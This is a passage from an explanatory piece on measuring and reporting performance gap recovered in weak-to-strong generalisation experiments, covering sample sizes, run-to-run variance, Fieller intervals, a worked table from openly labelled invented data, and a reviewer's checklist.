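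SE(PGR)² = 1.5 × 0.16 / (n × D²)

where n is the number of test questions and D is the gap as a fraction. The 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2, and the 1.5 is 1 + 0.5² + 0.5². Setting the left side to 0.01 gives

n = 24 / D²

| Gap D (points) | Questions needed, independent errors | Questions needed, paired scoring with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 170 | 80 |
| 30 | 270 | 130 |
| 15 | 1,070 | 530 |
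| 5 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 30,000 |

The constant would be 37.5 if the accuracies were all near 50 per cent and 13.5 if they were near 90, so 24 is on the cautious side for near-peer supervisors. By the same formula, GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, is large enough to meet the target only for gaps of at least 13 or 14 points. A test of 5,000 items, the number of chess puzzles Burns and colleagues used, is large enough for gaps of at least about 7 points.

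Paired scoring multiplies the number of questions needed by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two models' results. In Miller's fictional comparisons, ρ runs from 0.37 to 0.64, which would cut the 9,600 questions to between 3,500 and 6,000. The reduction is smallest for the weakest supervisors. If a supervisor scores 52 per cent and the ceiling model scores 90, their results can't have a correlation above about 0.35, because most of the supervisor's mistakes must fall on questions that the ceiling model gets right. The reduction can be larger for near-peer supervisors, where it is needed, because their results can correlate much more strongly with the ceiling model's.

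Averaging several answers per question also helps if the models write out their reasoning and their answers vary between attempts. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers cuts it by more than two thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing and averaging together can detect differences several times smaller. The invented team's models give the same yes or no every time, so the team can only use pairing.

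Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. With plausible inputs, detecting a 3-point difference 80 per cent of the time takes 969 questions. That is too few for PGR, because a true 3-point gap would be only 2.8 standard errors on a test of that size. Reaching the four-standard-error minimum would take about twice as many questions.

### Why a bigger test doesn't replace more training runs

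The formula for n accounts only for the random choice of test questions. Suppose each model's accuracy also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, a rough estimate from the two Mistral-7B runs that Guo and Yang reported. With a 5-point gap and one run per model, that variation alone gives PGR a standard error of about 0.15, so the team would miss its target however many questions the test had.

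*Phantom Gains* (2026) reports a real case from experiments in which a model trains on its own answers. Three runs of a majority-vote method differed only in their random seed and were scored on the same 175 problems. In one run, the model learned to solve 20 problems and lost the ability to solve 11. In the other two runs it lost more than it gained, with 19 learned and 29 lost in one, and 18 learned and 24 lost in the other. A longer test would have measured each run more precisely, but it couldn't have shown which run was typical.

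More runs don't make up for a short test either. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two kinds of neural network in a simulated grid world. Detecting a true difference of 20 percentage points between them takes 3 seeds, 10 points takes 11, and 5 points takes 43. But with only 64 test maps, no number of seeds would be enough to estimate one network's success rate to within 5 points. The seed counts are a poor guide to how many runs a weak-to-strong experiment needs, because they come from reinforcement learning, where runs may well vary more than in fine-tuning.

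The invented team settles for 1,600 questions and one run of each model, which meets the target for gaps of about 12 points or more. Validation scores for the supervisors and the ceiling model suggest that two of the five gaps will be much narrower, so the team knows before training any students that it won't get useful PGRs for those two.

### The results

The ceiling is 90 per cent. The team uses a standard error of 1 point for every accuracy, which is correct for 1,600 questions at 80 per cent accuracy. The exact figure falls from 1.25 points at 52 per cent accuracy to 0.75 at 90 per cent. The gap then has a standard error of 1.4 points in every row. The team treats the accuracies as independent when calculating the intervals.

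| W (%) | S (%) | Gap D (points) | Gap in standard errors | PGR | 95% Fieller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 63 | 38 | 26.9 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| 60 | 74 | 30 | 21.2 | 0.47 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| 75 | 83 | 15 | 10.6 | 0.53 | 0.37 to 0.70 |
| 85 | 87.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.50 | −0.08 to 1.08 |
| 88 | 88.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.25 | any value |

### Which PGRs to print

The team wrote down a rule before training the students:

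- If the gap is at least four standard errors, print PGR with its interval.
- If the gap is between 1.96 and four standard errors, print both with a warning, and keep the value out of averages and rankings.
- If the gap is below 1.96 standard errors, or negative, print the accuracies and no PGR.

The lower cut-off is where the Fieller set becomes unbounded, and the upper one is the minimum taken from clinical trials. Neither depends on S, so the team can't use them to hide a disappointing student result.

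The supervisors at 60 and 75 per cent pass easily, and would probably pass even if the reported standard errors were much too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found in 2026 that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the errors here were 60 per cent too small, the true ones would be 2.5 times as large. The 15-point gap would then still be 4.2 standard errors wide, but the interval for its PGR would run from 0.09 to 0.99.

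The supervisor at 52 per cent passes by the widest margin, but its PGR needs a warning for two other reasons. On 1,600 questions, a guesser would score 52 per cent or better about 5.5 per cent of the time, so the team hasn't shown at the usual 5 per cent level that this supervisor beats chance. The team also has no zero-shot baseline. If the strong model could already score 65 per cent from a prompt, training on these labels made it worse. The PGR's narrow interval of 0.22 to 0.35 doesn't address either problem.

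At 85 per cent, the interval includes both 0 and 1, so the student may have gained nothing on its supervisor or may have matched the ceiling. This row is also close to the upper cut-off. With the exact sampling errors instead of the rounded 1 point, the gap would be 4.3 standard errors wide and the interval would run from 0.03 to 0.92. Adding a run-to-run standard deviation of half a point would reduce the gap to 3.7 standard errors. Such a small detail shouldn't move the row from trustworthy to worthless, which is the main argument for a warning category. A stricter team could reasonably leave this PGR out.

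For the supervisor at 88 per cent, the report gives only accuracies, because the PGR of 0.25 rests on a gain of half a point, or 8 questions out of 1,600. One more point for the student would have made it 0.75, and one fewer would have made it −0.25. Averaging the PGRs from many repeats of the experiment might not help. Franz points out that when the numerator and denominator are both pure noise around zero, the average of many ratios is no more informative than a single one, which is another reason to average the accuracies instead.

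The last row has to stay in the table, because the 95 per cent guarantee applies across all the sets, including unbounded ones. Franz describes a proposal by Tsao and Hwang (1998) to state the confidence as 100 per cent for an unbounded set and 95 per cent for the others. The 100 per cent is correct for the last row, since "any value" can't be wrong. Printing "any value" in the PGR column is a simpler way to say this.

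### The finished table

Miller recommends reporting the number of questions with every result and putting the standard error in parentheses under each score. If the questions come in groups, the number of groups should be reported too. Here the standard errors are the same in every row, so they can go in a caption.

*Invented data. One student model with a ceiling of 90 per cent, 1,600 independent test questions, one training run per model. Standard errors are 1 point for each accuracy and 1.4 points for each gap, gain and distance. Intervals leave out variation between training runs.*

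| W (%) | S (%) | Gap D (points) | Absolute gain (points) | Distance to ceiling (points) | PGR (95% interval) | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 63 | 38 | 11 | 27 | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.35) | Supervisor may be guessing; no zero-shot baseline |
| 60 | 74 | 30 | 14 | 16 | 0.47 (0.39 to 0.55) | |
| 75 | 83 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 0.53 (0.37 to 0.70) | |
| 85 | 87.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 (−0.08 to 1.08) | Gap under four standard errors |
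| 88 | 88.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Any value | Gap not distinguishable from zero |

The data allow the team to write something like this:

Student accuracy rose from 63 to 87.5 per cent as supervisor accuracy rose from 52 to 85 per cent. With supervisors at 60 and 75 per cent, the student closed about half the gap to its ceiling. With supervisors at 85 and 88 per cent, the gap was too narrow for us to estimate the share recovered.

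Someone who saw only the five PGRs (0.29, 0.47, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.25) would be tempted to write something more exciting:

> Recovery peaks with a mid-strength supervisor and collapses for the strongest.

There is no evidence of a collapse. The strongest supervisor produced the most accurate student, at 88.5 per cent. If that student had answered 8 more questions correctly, its PGR would have been 0.50, the same as in the row above.

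The peak is no better supported, because the PGRs at 60 and 75 per cent differ by 0.07, with a standard error of 0.09. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for paired and clustered comparisons of this kind, found the same problem on a public leaderboard, where a third of the differences between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The rise in PGR from 0.29 to 0.47 is harder to judge. The difference is 3.5 standard errors, so it remains significant after correcting for all ten pairs of supervisors. But the rise depends on a single student trained by a near-chance supervisor, and such students might differ widely between runs.

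A convincing trend across single runs can be due to chance. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model's error rate fell from 4.9 to 3.5 per cent as its training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 items. With three new seeds at each of the four sizes, the error rate averaged about 4 per cent at every size, so the original trend was just variation between seeds. The invented team should retrain the students at 52 and 60 per cent several times before it claims that PGR rises between them.

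### A reviewer's checklist

1. Does the paper give W, S and C for every result, with the number of test questions and training runs?
2. How many standard errors wide is each gap? Below four, PGR needs a warning, and below about two it shouldn't be there.
3. Did the researchers choose their cut-off and their tasks before they saw the students' scores? Are the excluded results still available?
4. Do the intervals include the errors in W and C as well as S? Do they cover variation between training runs, or does the paper admit that they don't?
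5. Does the weakest supervisor beat chance, and does its student beat a zero-shot baseline? Wen and colleagues ran one with a highly optimised prompt alongside their trained baselines.
6. Did the ceiling model get the same extra training steps as the student?
7. Did anyone use true test labels to pick the student's checkpoint, seed or settings?
8. If the paper claims a trend in PGR across supervisors, what does a plot of S against W look like?
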